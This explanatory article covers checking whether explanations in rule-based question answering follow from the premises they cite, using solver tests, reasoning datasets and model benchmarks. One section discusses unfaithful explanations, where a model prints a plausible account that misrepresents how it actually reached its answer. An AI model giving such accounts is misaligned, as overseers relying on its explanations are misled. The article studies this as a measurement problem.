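# Checking that logic-based explanations in question answering follow from the premises they cite

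## What a traceable explanation is, and the four things that can be checked

A question answering program takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. In rule-based question answering, the program also receives a numbered list of rules and facts, called premises, and must base its answer on them alone. An explanation of the answer is traceable when it cites premises by number, so that a reader can check whether the answer follows from them.

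Many of these systems use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM can write a fluent explanation that cites premises by number even when the answer does not follow from them, which is why the citations are worth checking.

The XAI Challenge 2025, a competition on university rules that asked for "logic-grounded natural language explanations", set a simple version of this task. *Bridging LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning in Educational QA Systems* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. A system received a question and a list of premises in English, and could not look anything up elsewhere. It had to return an answer (Yes, No, Uncertain, a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option), the numbers of the premises that support it, and a short explanation built on those premises. In one sample record, the question is whether a student who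 attends every lecture but never submits the research paper still fails, despite a better chance in the final exam. The answer is Yes, from premises 2 and 4: attendance raises the chance of passing the exam, and nobody who fails to submit the paper passes the course.

### The running example

Take a student named Lan and six premises. The question is whether Lan may graduate.

| No. | Premise | Formula |
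|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whoever passes the lab exam and submits the report passes the course. | ∀x ((PassesLab(x) ∧ SubmitsReport(x)) → PassesCourse(x)) |
| 2 | Whoever passes the course may graduate. | ∀x (PassesCourse(x) → MayGraduate(x)) |
| 3 | Whoever passes the lab exam and submits the report may graduate. | ∀x ((PassesLab(x) ∧ SubmitsReport(x)) → MayGraduate(x)) |
| 4 | Lan passed the lab exam. | PassesLab(lan) |
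| 5 | Lan submitted the report. | SubmitsReport(lan) |
| 6 | Scholarship holders attend a seminar. | ∀x (HoldsScholarship(x) → AttendsSeminar(x)) |

The formulas are in first-order logic (FOL), a formal language that uses predicates and a few signs. A predicate stands for a property, so PassesLab(lan) means that Lan passed the lab exam. The signs are ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not", → for "if … then", ∀x for "for all x" and ∃x for "there exists an x". FOL has no sign for permission, so "may graduate" becomes a single predicate. The formulas also leave out tense, so "passes" in premise 1 and "passed" in premise 4 share a predicate. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) also ignore tense in *FOLIO*, a collection of reasoning problems with a formula for every sentence.

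The statement to prove is MayGraduate(lan), and two steps are enough:

- Step 1, from premises 1, 4 and 5: Lan passes the course. PassesCourse(lan)
- Step 2, from step 1 and premise 2: Lan may graduate. MayGraduate(lan)

A step's support is the premises and earlier steps it cites. In ordinary language, the explanation might read: "Lan passed the lab exam (4) and submitted the report (5), so Lan passes the course (1). Whoever passes the course may graduate (2), so Lan may graduate." The list of premise numbers is 1, 2, 4, 5.

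A second, shorter proof uses premise 3 to derive graduation from premises 4 and 5 in one step, without mentioning the course. Both proofs are correct. Premise 6 is irrelevant to the question.

### Entailment as a solver test

In logic, a conclusion follows from a set of premises (the premises "entail" it) exactly when it is true in every situation where all the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* defines a situation, technically called an "interpretation", as a collection of objects and a specification of which objects each predicate holds of.

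Nobody can go through all the situations one by one, since there are infinitely many. The way around this is to look for a counterexample, a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion false. If S is the set of premises and C the conclusion, then

S entails C exactly when S together with ¬C is unsatisfiable,

where "unsatisfiable" means that no situation makes all those formulas true at once. A solver is a program that tests this. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a page of the guide to the solver Z3, has the same recipe for single formulas: to prove a formula, ask Z3 to satisfy its negation, and the proof succeeds when Z3 reports that nothing does.

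For Lan, the solver receives premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the negated conclusion ¬MayGraduate(lan). Lan meets the condition of premise 1 because of premises 4 and 5, so Lan passes the course. Premise 2 then implies that Lan may graduate, which contradicts the negated conclusion. The set is therefore unsatisfiable, so the premises entail the original conclusion.

If we drop premise 5 and run the test again, there is a counterexample. It is a world containing only Lan, who passed the lab exam, never submitted the report, did not pass the course and may not graduate. Premises 1 and 2 are true in that world because their conditions fail, and premise 4 is true outright. Premises 1, 2 and 4 therefore do not entail that Lan may graduate, so an explanation that cites only those three is incomplete. The solver can print the counterexample, which shows where the gap is.

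This test is unreliable when the premises contradict each other, because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. Suppose someone adds "Lan did not pass the lab exam" to the list. Premise 4 and the new premise cannot both be true, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable" whatever the conclusion is, and both "Lan may graduate" and "Lan may not graduate" would pass the test. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026), which uses Z3 to test the steps of human-written proofs, separately checks whether the statements supporting a step can all be true together. If they can't, it does not count the step as entailed.

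The other feature is that adding premises never removes a consequence. If an explanation cites premise 6 along with 1, 2, 4 and 5, the solver still reports that the entailment holds. A single run of the test therefore detects missing premises but not unnecessary ones.

The solver also works only on formulas, not on the English sentences. If someone has translated a sentence into the wrong formula, the reasoning can be valid but apply to a different rule from the one the sentence states.

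### True, False and Uncertain

A yes-or-no question needs two runs of the test. The label is True if the premises entail the statement, False if they entail its negation, and Uncertain (Unknown in some datasets) if they entail neither. Han and colleagues had annotators write premises, conclusions and labels, then ran a theorem prover over the formulas to check the labels.

A False label needs a proof just as a True label does. In an example from Ansari and Liza, the stated conclusion is that a computer monitor called LG34 does not have a resolution of 1080p. In the human-written proof, LG34 is in the lab, and all monitors in the lab are cheaper than their original prices, so LG34 is too. A monitor cheaper than its original price has a resolution of 1080p, so LG34 has that resolution. This proves the negation of the stated conclusion, so the label is False.

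People and models tend to miss the label Uncertain. Whether Lan attends a seminar is Uncertain, because premise 6 covers only scholarship holders and the premises don't establish that Lan is one. Lan could attend or not without making any premise false. Answering "No" would require two more premises: that Lan has no scholarship, and that nobody without a scholarship attends. Han and colleagues show GPT-4, then one of the most capable models available, making a similar mistake. The premises were that a moth is not a butterfly, that butterflies have thin antennae, and that Cerura vinula is a moth. Asked whether Cerura vinula lacks thin antennae, GPT-4 answered True. The correct label is Unknown, since the premises leave open what antennae moths have.

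All this assumes an open world, the convention that what cannot be proved is uncertain. Under the closed-world convention, what cannot be proved counts as false. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, built question sets of both kinds, with three labels in the open world and two, True and False, in the closed one. In a closed world, "Lan does not attend a seminar" is True because nothing on the list proves that Lan attends one. The graduation question has the same answer under both conventions.

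The right convention depends on the material. A registrar's list of submitted reports is closed, so a student who is not on it has not submitted. A few regulations copied from a longer rulebook are better read as open, since a missing rule may be elsewhere in the rulebook. A system that uses the wrong convention without saying so will give wrong answers with explanations that look sound.

The choice also affects what an explanation can cite. In a closed world, "no" may rest on the absence of a premise, which has no number to cite. Tafjord and colleagues therefore give each fact assumed false its own identifier in their proofs. A new premise can also reverse a closed-world answer. For example, adding "Lan holds a scholarship" changes the seminar answer from No to Yes. In an open world, a new premise can settle an uncertain question but never cancels something already proved. Uncertain answers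 have no proof to cite because no set of premises entails them, so Ansari and Liza leave them out of their check.

### Four properties that come apart

An answer and its explanation can be checked for four things: whether the answer is correct, whether the citation is adequate, whether the steps are valid, and whether the explanation is faithful. Some of these can hold while others fail, as small changes to Lan's case show.

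The first thing to check is whether the answer is correct, meaning that it is the label the premises determine. Asked whether it is true that Lan may not graduate, a system might work through the two steps above, conclude that Lan may graduate, and then print "Yes" because it has lost track of the "not". The answer is wrong even though the steps are valid, the cited premises are exactly the ones the derived conclusion needs, and the system did use the derivation to decide.

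This variant can occur only when the proof's conclusion differs from the label the system prints, because a printed answer that follows from consistent premises cannot be wrong. Correctness is therefore the least independent of the four, though this variant does occur in real output. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) report that in *GRACE*, a benchmark in which people judged LLM reasoning step by step, some chains of reasoning end in a wrong answer even though the given text supports every step.

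Citation is adequate when the cited premises entail the explanation's conclusion and would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. It can fail by under-citation (too few premises to entail the conclusion) or by over-citation (premises the conclusion does not need). Over-citation can occur even when nothing else is wrong. For example, a system might run both proofs and report both: "By 1, 4 and 5, Lan passes the course, and so by 2 may graduate. Premise 3, with 4 and 5, gives the same result." The answer is right, each step follows, and the report matches what the system did. But the explanation cites all five premises, and the conclusion would still follow without premise 3, or without premises 1 and 2. A careful human might well mention both proofs, and doing so is a fault only if the reader takes the list to mean that the answer depends on every premise in it.

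An explanation can cite every premise it needs and still contain an invalid step. Consider this explanation: "Lan passed the lab exam (4), and so passes the course (1). Lan also submitted the report (5), and so may graduate (2)." It cites 1, 2, 4 and 5, the same premises as the good version, and the answer is right. Suppose the system did reason this way, so that the explanation is also faithful. The first step is still invalid, because premises 1 and 4 do not entail that Lan passes the course without the report, which is cited only in the second step. Step validity means that the support a step cites entails the step's conclusion, and only checking each step against its own support will find this error. Ansari and Liza build their method around the fact that a proof can establish the required answer and still contain steps that do not follow from what they cite.

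In the test set of Pham and colleagues, 49.5% of the reasoning chains with at least one unsupported step still reached the correct answer. That figure comes from 437 chains chosen because three LLM judges had disagreed about them, so it applies to hard cases and is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary output. The models were also small or mid-sized by the standards of late 2026.

*LogiNumSynth* (2025), which covers problems that mix logic with arithmetic, includes a case where a wrong step still led to a correct answer. A model computed 26047 where the correct value was 25913. It then used the wrong number in min(88 × 26047 − 96, −69), which takes the smaller of two values and so equals −69 with either number. Checking only the answer would have given the model full marks, but its steps scored 0.6. In another case, the model got five of six steps right but made an error in the final computation,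 so its answer scored zero.

Faithfulness depends on the inference that actually produced the answer, which is outside the text of the explanation. Suppose a system takes the shortcut from premises 3, 4 and 5 straight to graduation, then prints the two-step explanation through premises 1 and 2 because explanations of that shape are common in its training data. Or suppose it makes no inference and guesses "Yes". In both cases, the printed explanation matches the good one in the running example word for word, with a correct answer, an exact citation list and two valid steps, but it is a false account of how the system reached its answer.

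*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A program trained on human explanations to write justifications after the fact may produce very plausible ones, with no guarantee that they are faithful. Since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers have to rely on indirect tests, whose results can differ from task to task and from model to model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this "an open validation problem". Running a solver on Lan's premises can't show whether the explanation is faithful, because the faithful and the unfaithful explanation consist of the same formulas.

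The word "faithful" also has a second use, which causes confusion. Pham and colleagues distinguish process faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects the model's internal decision process, from context faithfulness, which is whether the given text supports each step. Lan's shortcut concerns process faithfulness. Context faithfulness is close to step validity, except that a step may draw on anything in the given text, cited or not. A step can have process faithfulness without context faithfulness, or the reverse. In *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues make a similar point about validity, that written reasoning may reflect exactly what a model relied on and still be incorrect.

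### What a student needs from each

University regulations are a good test of whether these distinctions matter in practice. *EXACT 2026*, the announcement by Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology (HCMUT) of the competition's second edition, includes a sample query from a student who scored 8 points in the final exam, missed the lab exam and hopes for a B. The sample answer is No, because missing the lab exam means zero for lab work, and under Regulation 13 a student with zero lab points cannot pass. HCMUT argues that without an explanation, nobody can trace the error in a wrong answer, or see how the system reached a right one and whether anything verified it.

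The student needs a correct answer to decide whether to register for the ceremony or repeat the course, and needs correct citations to look something up or contest it. If Lan's explanation leaves out premise 5, Lan has no warning that the right to graduate depends on the report, and may not think to check that the office has recorded it. If a refusal cites a premise it doesn't need, the student may appeal against a rule that made no difference. The premise numbers also help to catch premises that are out of date or untrue. No logical test can find these faults, and the student is often the person best placed to notice them.

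Invalid steps cause harm when people reuse the reasoning. A student who reads that Lan passed the lab exam "and so passes the course" will wrongly learn that passing the exam is enough. A friend who hears this from the student and skips the report will fail, even though the answer about Lan was right.

Faithfulness is harder to argue for here, because if the cited premises are true and the proof is valid, Lan may graduate however the system reached its answer. Researchers disagree over whether validity or faithfulness matters more. The case for faithfulness is strongest when someone uses the explanation to predict what the system will do next. Suppose another student, Minh, passed the course through transferred credits and never sat the lab exam. Lan's explanation implies that the system will apply premise 2 and let Minh graduate, but a system that uses only premise 3 will not. An official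 who reads a few sensible explanations and decides that the system can handle the rest of the cohort unsupervised is making the same kind of prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. When there are legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

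## Question sets whose proofs are known

To test a checker for cited premises, researchers need questions whose correct citations they already know. Lan's six premises are few enough for a person to find both proofs by hand, but a proper test takes hundreds or thousands of questions. Researchers have built such collections in two ways. Some generate the logic first and then translate it into English, so the proof exists before the question does. Others start from sentences that people wrote and have someone work out the proof.

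### Rules and facts from templates

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, the earliest collection described here. To generate it, a program randomly draws up to 16 facts and up to 9 rules in logical form. It applies every rule whose condition holds, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows, recording how it derived each new fact. Some questions ask about the derived facts, some about their negations, and some about statements that can't be proved from the facts and rules. Templates then turn the logical forms into English. In one sample, Bob is big, big people are rough and rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true.

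The depth of a question is the number of rules that must fire in sequence to answer it. Clark and colleagues measure it along the shallowest proof. Lan's graduation question would therefore have depth 1, because premise 3 answers it in one step, although the proof through the course takes two. An explanation longer than the recorded depth may still be good.

RuleTaker uses the closed-world convention. Tafjord and colleagues found three faults in its theories (sets of facts and rules) when they built ProofWriter from it. Some theories contained negated facts, which are redundant in a closed world and which RuleTaker's formalism forbids. Some rules had conditions such as "if someone is not blue", whose meaning depends on which people the theory covers. A bug had also let through theories whose facts could have more than one valid set of truth values. Tafjord and colleagues generated new theories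 without these faults and also made an open-world version.

ProofWriter is useful for checking citations mainly because it stores every proof of each provable answer. A record of Lan's question would hold both proofs, and a checker could accept either. Some depth-5 questions have more than 3,000 proofs, because the alternative derivations of each intermediate fact can be combined. If a proof rests on four intermediate facts and each has eight independent derivations, there are 4,096 combinations.

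### A ProofWriter record, decoded

One of ProofWriter's sample questions asks whether Charlie is quiet. The theory includes irrelevant facts, such as that Erin is young, and these five sentences:

| Label | Sentence |
|---|---|
| rule18 | If someone is big and young then they are quiet. |
| fact5 | Charlie is big. |
| rule12 | Kind people are young. |
| rule11 | If someone is blue then they are kind. |
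| fact16 | Charlie is blue. |

The answer is True, and the proof looks like this:

```
# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16
```

A key after the string lists the three conclusions: Charlie is quiet (conc1), Charlie is young (conc2), and Charlie is kind (conc3).

The string is in Polish notation, which puts each operator before the things it joins. The sign # takes two items. The first is a rule and its conclusion, with % between them, and the second is whatever satisfies the rule's condition. The sign & takes the next two items and joins them with "and". It is easiest to read the proof from the right-hand end:

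- fact16 satisfies rule11, so Charlie is kind (conc3).
- conc3 satisfies rule12, so Charlie is young (conc2).
- fact5 and conc2 together satisfy rule18, so Charlie is quiet (conc1).

The record therefore lists all the cited sentences (5, 11, 12, 16 and 18), the support for each step, and each intermediate conclusion in words. This is enough to test a checker on both the citations and the validity of each step.

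In the same notation, with premises 1 to 3 as rules and premises 4 and 5 as facts, Lan's two proofs are:

```
# rule2%conc1 # rule1%conc2 & fact4 fact5
# rule3%conc1 & fact4 fact5
```

When a question had several proofs, Tafjord and colleagues trained their models on one of the shortest. For Lan's question, that would mean training only on the second line, although the dataset also counts the first as correct.

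The sentence labels vary by task. Tafjord and colleagues marked every sentence "sent" plus a number in the text they gave their models for generating proofs, but for another task they marked facts "triple" and rules "rule". Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) complain in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* that extracting the proofs takes extra code. Many questions also have no proof. The depth-5 test set has about 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5 and another 8,000 that are unprovable, for which the stored proof is "None". Tests of citations should leave these out. It also helps to state the release and the world convention, since the original and repaired theories differ. *FOL-Proof* (2026), for example, specifies release V2020.12.3 and its closed-world, depth-5 test questions.

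### Invented categories

A model given "Fae is a cat" and asked whether Fae is a carnivore can answer from facts about cats learned in training, without using the premises. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, designed PrOntoQA to prevent this by using invented categories, such as "wumpus".

Their program first makes a hierarchy of 3 to 10 categories, each a subtype of the next. It places an individual in one category and walks one, three or five steps up the hierarchy, and these steps form the proof. It then writes the hierarchy, the question and the steps as simple sentences. It also adds distracting sentences so that a model can't guess the answer from the shape of the text.

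PrOntoQA can also use real words, either in true statements or in random, false ones such as "All mammals are cats". Comparing the versions shows how much world knowledge helps. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, did about as well with the invented categories as with the false statements, and much better with the true ones, where it could skip steps by using background knowledge.

In one record, the premises include "Each cat is a carnivore" and "Every carnivore is not herbivorous", and the question is whether Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. The stored reasoning restates each premise it uses instead of citing it by number. It also changes the wording, so "Each cat is a carnivore" becomes "Cats are carnivores". Word-for-word matching would fail to link these two sentences, but the grammar is simple enough for a parser to turn both into the same formula. Saparov and He use this kind of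 parsing to check and classify a model's steps.

Every question in PrOntoQA has exactly one proof, and every step uses the same pattern of inference, from "all A are B" and "x is A" to "x is B". This makes scoring simple, but a scorer that wrongly rejects every proof except the stored one will look perfect on PrOntoQA and then fail on Lan's question.

PrOntoQA's code is public, so it is easy to generate new problems, which is useful when a model may have seen the published ones in training. *FOL-Proof* used 9,000 new problems, 500 for each combination of hierarchy type, sentence order and proof length.

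### Trees of science facts

Rules about blue people and wumpuses are very different from the explanations people give each other. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, for which three trained annotators took real grade-school science questions with known answers and wrote out why each answer holds. An annotator started from a pool of science facts, combined two or three of them into an intermediate conclusion written as a sentence, and continued until the tree reached the answer. This took about 20 minutes per question, and a second person then reviewed each step.

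The notation is easier to read than ProofWriter's. One tree about volcanic eruptions is:

```
sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot
```

Facts 2 and 5 together give the intermediate conclusion int1. That conclusion and fact 4 give the hypothesis, which is the question and its answer rewritten as a statement.

EntailmentBank uses the word "entailment" more loosely than logic does. A step counts if its conclusion is one that "a person would typically infer". One sample step takes the facts that a compound is made of two or more elements chemically combined and that sodium chloride is made of two elements chemically combined, and concludes that sodium chloride is a compound. Most readers would accept this because they take the first fact as a definition. Translated literally into logic, it means only that every compound is made of combined elements. Other things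 could be too, so a solver would reject the step. EntailmentBank is therefore a better test for methods that judge steps in ordinary language than for methods that translate them into logic.

It also stores only one tree per question, which can lower the scores of correct trees. When Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 trees that a model had built from the right facts, they judged 58% to be correct, against about 36% by automatic comparison with the stored trees. One reason is that the same three facts can lead to the hypothesis in one step or two, and the automatic comparison gives no credit for steps that are grouped differently.

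### Stories that people wrote, with formulas

FOLIO pairs each natural-language sentence with a logical formula. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues collected the stories in two ways. For 304 of them, annotators opened random Wikipedia pages for ideas and wrote premises and conclusions from scratch. For the other 183, a program chained together syllogisms (arguments with two premises and one conclusion) into an abstract template, and annotators filled in real nouns and phrases. Most conclusions from the second method need five to eight premises, compared with one to five for the Wikipedia stories. The project took 980 hours, part of which went into adding premises that people leave out because they seem obvious, for example that if place A is inside place B, and B is inside C, then A is inside C.

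One story lists the six types of wild turkey (premise 1), rules out five of them for a turkey called Tom (premises 2 to 5), and states that Tom is a wild turkey (premise 6). Of its three conclusions, the one that Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey is True, the one that Tom is an Eastern wild turkey is False, and the one that someone called Joey is a wild turkey is Unknown.

FOLIO stores no proofs for these conclusions, but it includes the formulas, so a solver can work out which premises to cite. The first conclusion needs all six premises, because if any is dropped, Tom could be another type of turkey or not a wild turkey at all. The second needs only premise 2, that Tom is not an Eastern wild turkey, so a system that cites all six for it has over-cited. Researchers can therefore use FOLIO to test citation lists, but not to compare a system's steps with a human's.

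Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *P-FOLIO*, supplied the missing steps. Six annotators with training in logic wrote derivations for FOLIO's conclusions. For each step they recorded the premises or earlier steps it uses, the new statement in English, and the name of the inference rule. In a proof about a supposedly haunted house, for example, step D3 cites premise 3, that every creepy haunted house is a mansion house, and step D1, that an area with a mansion house is not urban. Step D3 concludes that a creepy haunted house is not in an urban area, and its label is "hypothetical syllogism", the rule for chaining two if-then statements. (A later step cites D10, which the proof doesn't contain.)

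P-FOLIO annotators could cite only one or two premises per step. Lan's step 1 cites three, so an annotator would have to split it into "Lan passed the lab exam and submitted the report", from premises 4 and 5, and "Lan passes the course", from that step and premise 1. A system can correctly combine these two steps into one, but its proof will then not match the reference explanation. Annotators also had to avoid proof by contradiction and proof by cases, though both are valid.

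Proofs of up to five steps took an average of five minutes to write, and those of six or more took an average of an hour. Yu and colleagues therefore had one person write one proof per question, although in a pilot different people sometimes found different proofs. Two annotators then checked each other's work. The intermediate steps have no formulas, so testing them with a solver requires translating them first.

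Yu and colleagues report 1,430 proofs in P-FOLIO, but Ansari and Liza found a written derivation for only 871 of 1,434 problems. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because conclusions labelled Unknown have no proof. All but three of the 871 are labelled True or False.

### Stories that a model wrote, around a proof

Qi and colleagues designed ProverQA to combine natural language with reliable proofs. A language model first writes a short background story about a character, starting from a random name and a keyword. A separate program builds the logic, working backwards from the goal. For example, it might set statement f3 to true and pick the rule "if f1 and f2, then f3". The theorem prover Prover9 works out which truth values f1 and f2 need, and the program then looks for rules that support those values. When the resulting tree is large enough, the language model turns the formulas into sentences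 that fit the story.

The program also adds facts and rules that the proof doesn't need. Some concern a different character and are easy to rule out. Others share statements with the real proof but support no conclusion, because one of their conditions remains uncertain. This second kind is a good test for over-citation, since a careless system may cite them.

Prover9 checks only the formulas, and a language model wrote the English sentences. Qi and colleagues had the model write each rule in a general form and in a form about one character, and keep the general form only if it agreed with common sense. "Everyone is either a musician or a poet" does not, so that rule applies only to the character Sawyer. This makes the stories more plausible but does not check whether each sentence means the same as its formula.

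*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that each problem comes with its chain of reasoning in symbols and in English. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) extends the generator so that every statement, premise and intermediate step has an explicit first-order logic formula, which makes it convenient to run a solver on each step.

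### How the sets compare

| Dataset | Size | Depth or steps | Labels | World | Proofs stored per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | Five sets of 100,000 questions | Depth 0–5 | True, False | Closed | One or more, if provable |
| ProofWriter | Five sets of 100,000 questions in each version | Depth 0–5 | True, False; also Unknown in the open version | Closed or open | All, if provable |
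| PrOntoQA | As many as needed | 1, 3 or 5 steps | True, False | Makes no difference | One, the only one |
| EntailmentBank | 1,840 trees, 5,881 steps | 1–17 steps, average 3.2 | None; the answer is given | Does not apply | One |
| FOLIO | 487 stories, about 1,430 conclusions | Depth 0–7 | True, False, Unknown | Open | None |
| P-FOLIO | 871 derivations for FOLIO conclusions | 0–20 steps | As in FOLIO | Open | One |
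| ProverQA | 1,500 problems, 500 per difficulty level | 1–2, 3–5 or 6–9 steps | True, False, Uncertain | Open | One reasoning tree |

Some papers call PrOntoQA a closed-world set. The closed-world assumption does not change its answers, because each question asks about the conclusion of a proof or its negation, which the premises always prove or disprove.

The open-world version of ProofWriter is the best first test of whether a checker handles citations correctly, because it stores every proof when a question has several and includes a proof for each False answer. PrOntoQA is a good second test of step checking because each question has only one proof, which makes any disagreement easy to trace. P-FOLIO is the closest to what a person would write about university rules, but its references need checking before use.

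### Certain proofs or natural sentences

The choice is mostly between proofs that are certain and sentences that people might write. A sentence made with a template is generated from a formula and has only one reading, whereas someone has to interpret natural text and can get it wrong.

*TANSAR* (2026) ran a solver on both kinds of data without any language model. On 600 open-world ProofWriter questions, the solver's answer matched the stored label every time. Of 204 FOLIO examples, five had formulas with syntax errors, and the solver matched the label on 187 of the other 199 (94%). Some of the 12 disagreements may be solver errors, because the solver uses an approximation that considers only the individuals named in the story plus one unnamed individual. Still, a checker that disagrees with a FOLIO label may be right, which is very unlikely with ProofWriter.

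The proofs in RuleTaker and ProofWriter are certain, but the text is monotonous. These datasets use 101 different words and 48 sentence structures, while FOLIO uses 4,351 words and 76 structures. A program that correctly translates "Kind people are young" into logic may still mistranslate a regulation with two exceptions and an "unless". A perfect result on ProofWriter is therefore evidence that a checker's logic works, but only weak evidence that it can translate real rules. It makes sense to debug a checker on ProofWriter, where nearly every disagreement comes from an error in the checker, and then move to FOLIO or P-FOLIO and have someone review the disagreements.

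Some question sets try to combine known proofs with more natural wording. ParaRules, a part of RuleTaker, has about 40,000 questions on theories that crowdworkers rephrased in their own words. "Bob is cold" might become a sentence about Bob sitting in the snow and crying. The proofs carry over from the original theories, but only where the new sentences keep the original meaning, which they sometimes don't. In one example, the fact that Alan is blue becomes a remark that Alan "tends to be rather blue", which is weaker. ProverQA, which uses a language model instead of crowdworkers, has a similar weakness.

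FOLIO's premises are natural text about the real world and are mostly true, so a model may be able to answer without using them, a problem that PrOntoQA avoids. The questions may also be in a model's training data, because FOLIO has been public since 2022. People have to write new FOLIO stories, whereas programs can generate new problems for PrOntoQA and ProverQA.

### How current models score

In *Prove What You Can* (2026), Canoğlu and Qara tested five recent models on small samples of four of these sets. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Most of these are light, fast versions, and stronger models probably do better. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, first when the models reasoned briefly in words, then with a method that adds a theorem prover. The model proposes a proof, and the prover checks each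 step. If the model answers Uncertain, the prover tries to settle the question from the premises and the steps that passed.

| Dataset | Questions | Model alone | With the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 200 | 99.5% | 100% |
| ProofWriter, open world | 225 | 87.0% | 96.8% |
| FOLIO | 182 | 80.9% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA, hard problems | 210 | 65.0% | 78.8% |

Scores on PrOntoQA no longer distinguish good models from better ones, and ProofWriter is close to that point, at least when a solver does the deduction. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, by then an old model, only to translate the problems for a solver, and got 99.67% of ProofWriter answers right. The same model scored 72.67% when it reasoned in words. Most of the difficulty in ProofWriter is therefore in chaining the rules rather than in translating the problems, which is easy.

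FOLIO has less room for improvement than its scores suggest. People with training in logic agreed with its labels 95.98% of the time, and the solver in *TANSAR* agreed 94% of the time, so a system scoring around 95% may be able to improve only by matching mistakes in the labels. Systems still have clear room to improve on the hard ProverQA problems. In a typical failure, a system derives several correct facts, stops before reaching the goal, and answers Uncertain.

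Smaller models are much less accurate. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on ProverQA problems with a method that rewards formally verified reasoning. The model's accuracy, averaged over three attempts, rose from 49.67% to 62.75% on FOLIO and from 48.67% to 67.33% on ProofWriter. It had not trained on either set, so it had learned something more general than ProverQA's patterns.

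Older results are mainly of historical interest. In 2020, a much smaller model trained by Clark and colleagues on RuleTaker questions answered new ones with 99% accuracy. GPT-4 scored 64.2% on FOLIO after seeing eight worked examples. When Qi and colleagues published ProverQA in early 2025, the best models they tested barely passed 50% on the hard problems, even when reasoning step by step.

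## Checking that the cited premises are sufficient and necessary

The accuracy figures for current models count only answers, so a system can score well while citing the wrong premises. If the question comes with formulas, a solver can check the cited premises without a reference explanation. If it doesn't, evaluators usually compare the cited premise numbers with a stored list. The two methods can give very different results, even on an example as small as Lan's.

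### The two solver tests

Let S be the set of cited premises and C the conclusion they should support. (If the answer is False, C is the negation of the statement in the question.)

- Sufficiency: S together with ¬C is unsatisfiable.
- Necessity: for every premise p in S, the set S without p, together with ¬C, is satisfiable.

A set that passes both tests is a minimal sufficient set. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions with many proofs, defines this as a set that entails the goal while no proper subset does. A set of four premises has 15 proper subsets, but dropping one premise at a time is enough to check them all. Every proper subset of S lacks at least one premise p, so it is contained in S without p, and if S without p doesn't entail C, no subset of it does. Checking a citation of n premises therefore takes n + 1 runs of the solver.

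For {1, 2, 4, 5}, the sufficiency run finds no counterexample and each of the four necessity runs finds one, so the set is sufficient and all four premises are necessary. Without premise 1, Lan could meet both requirements and still fail the course. Without premise 2, Lan could pass the course and have no right to graduate. Without premise 4 or 5, Lan could have missed the lab exam or the report. The set {3, 4, 5} also passes both tests.

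The citation {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} reports both proofs. It is sufficient but fails the necessity test because premises 1, 2 and 3 are each unnecessary, meaning that the other four premises are sufficient without it. Removing all three at once, however, would leave only premises 4 and 5, which entail nothing about graduation.

A more lenient test is whether a premise belongs to any minimal sufficient set. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, study programs that rewrite prose arguments as premises and a conclusion. They found that 32.2% of the arguments rewritten by an earlier program contained premises that the proof did not use. They now use a solver to remove such premises, but only when no valid proof uses them. On Lan's list, the solver would remove premise 6 and keep the other five. This is a safe way to remove unneeded premises,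 but it would not detect over-citation in an explanation that mixes two proofs.

Whether a premise is necessary also depends on exactly what the conclusion states. In the sample record of the XAI Challenge from Nguyen and colleagues, the student who skips the research paper fails "even though they have a higher chance" in the exam. The stored citation is premise 2, which is about the higher chance, and premise 4. If the formula for the conclusion includes the "even though" clause, both premises are necessary. If the translator leaves the clause out as a passing remark, premise 4 is enough and the stored citation has one premise too many.

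### Contradictory premises pass both tests

Contradictory premises entail everything, so they can form a minimal sufficient set. Suppose premise 7 is "Lan did not pass the lab exam", which contradicts premise 4, and a system cites only these two premises for the claim that Lan may graduate. The citation is absurd, but it is sufficient, and both premises are necessary because neither entails the claim alone.

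A further run, on the cited premises without ¬C, prevents this. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, train language models to write and correct programs for Z3, and they count a claim as entailed only if the premises can all be true together. They distinguish five outcomes:

| Premises alone | With the claim | With its negation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Inconsistent premises |
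| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Entailed |
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | Contradicted |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Possible but not forced |
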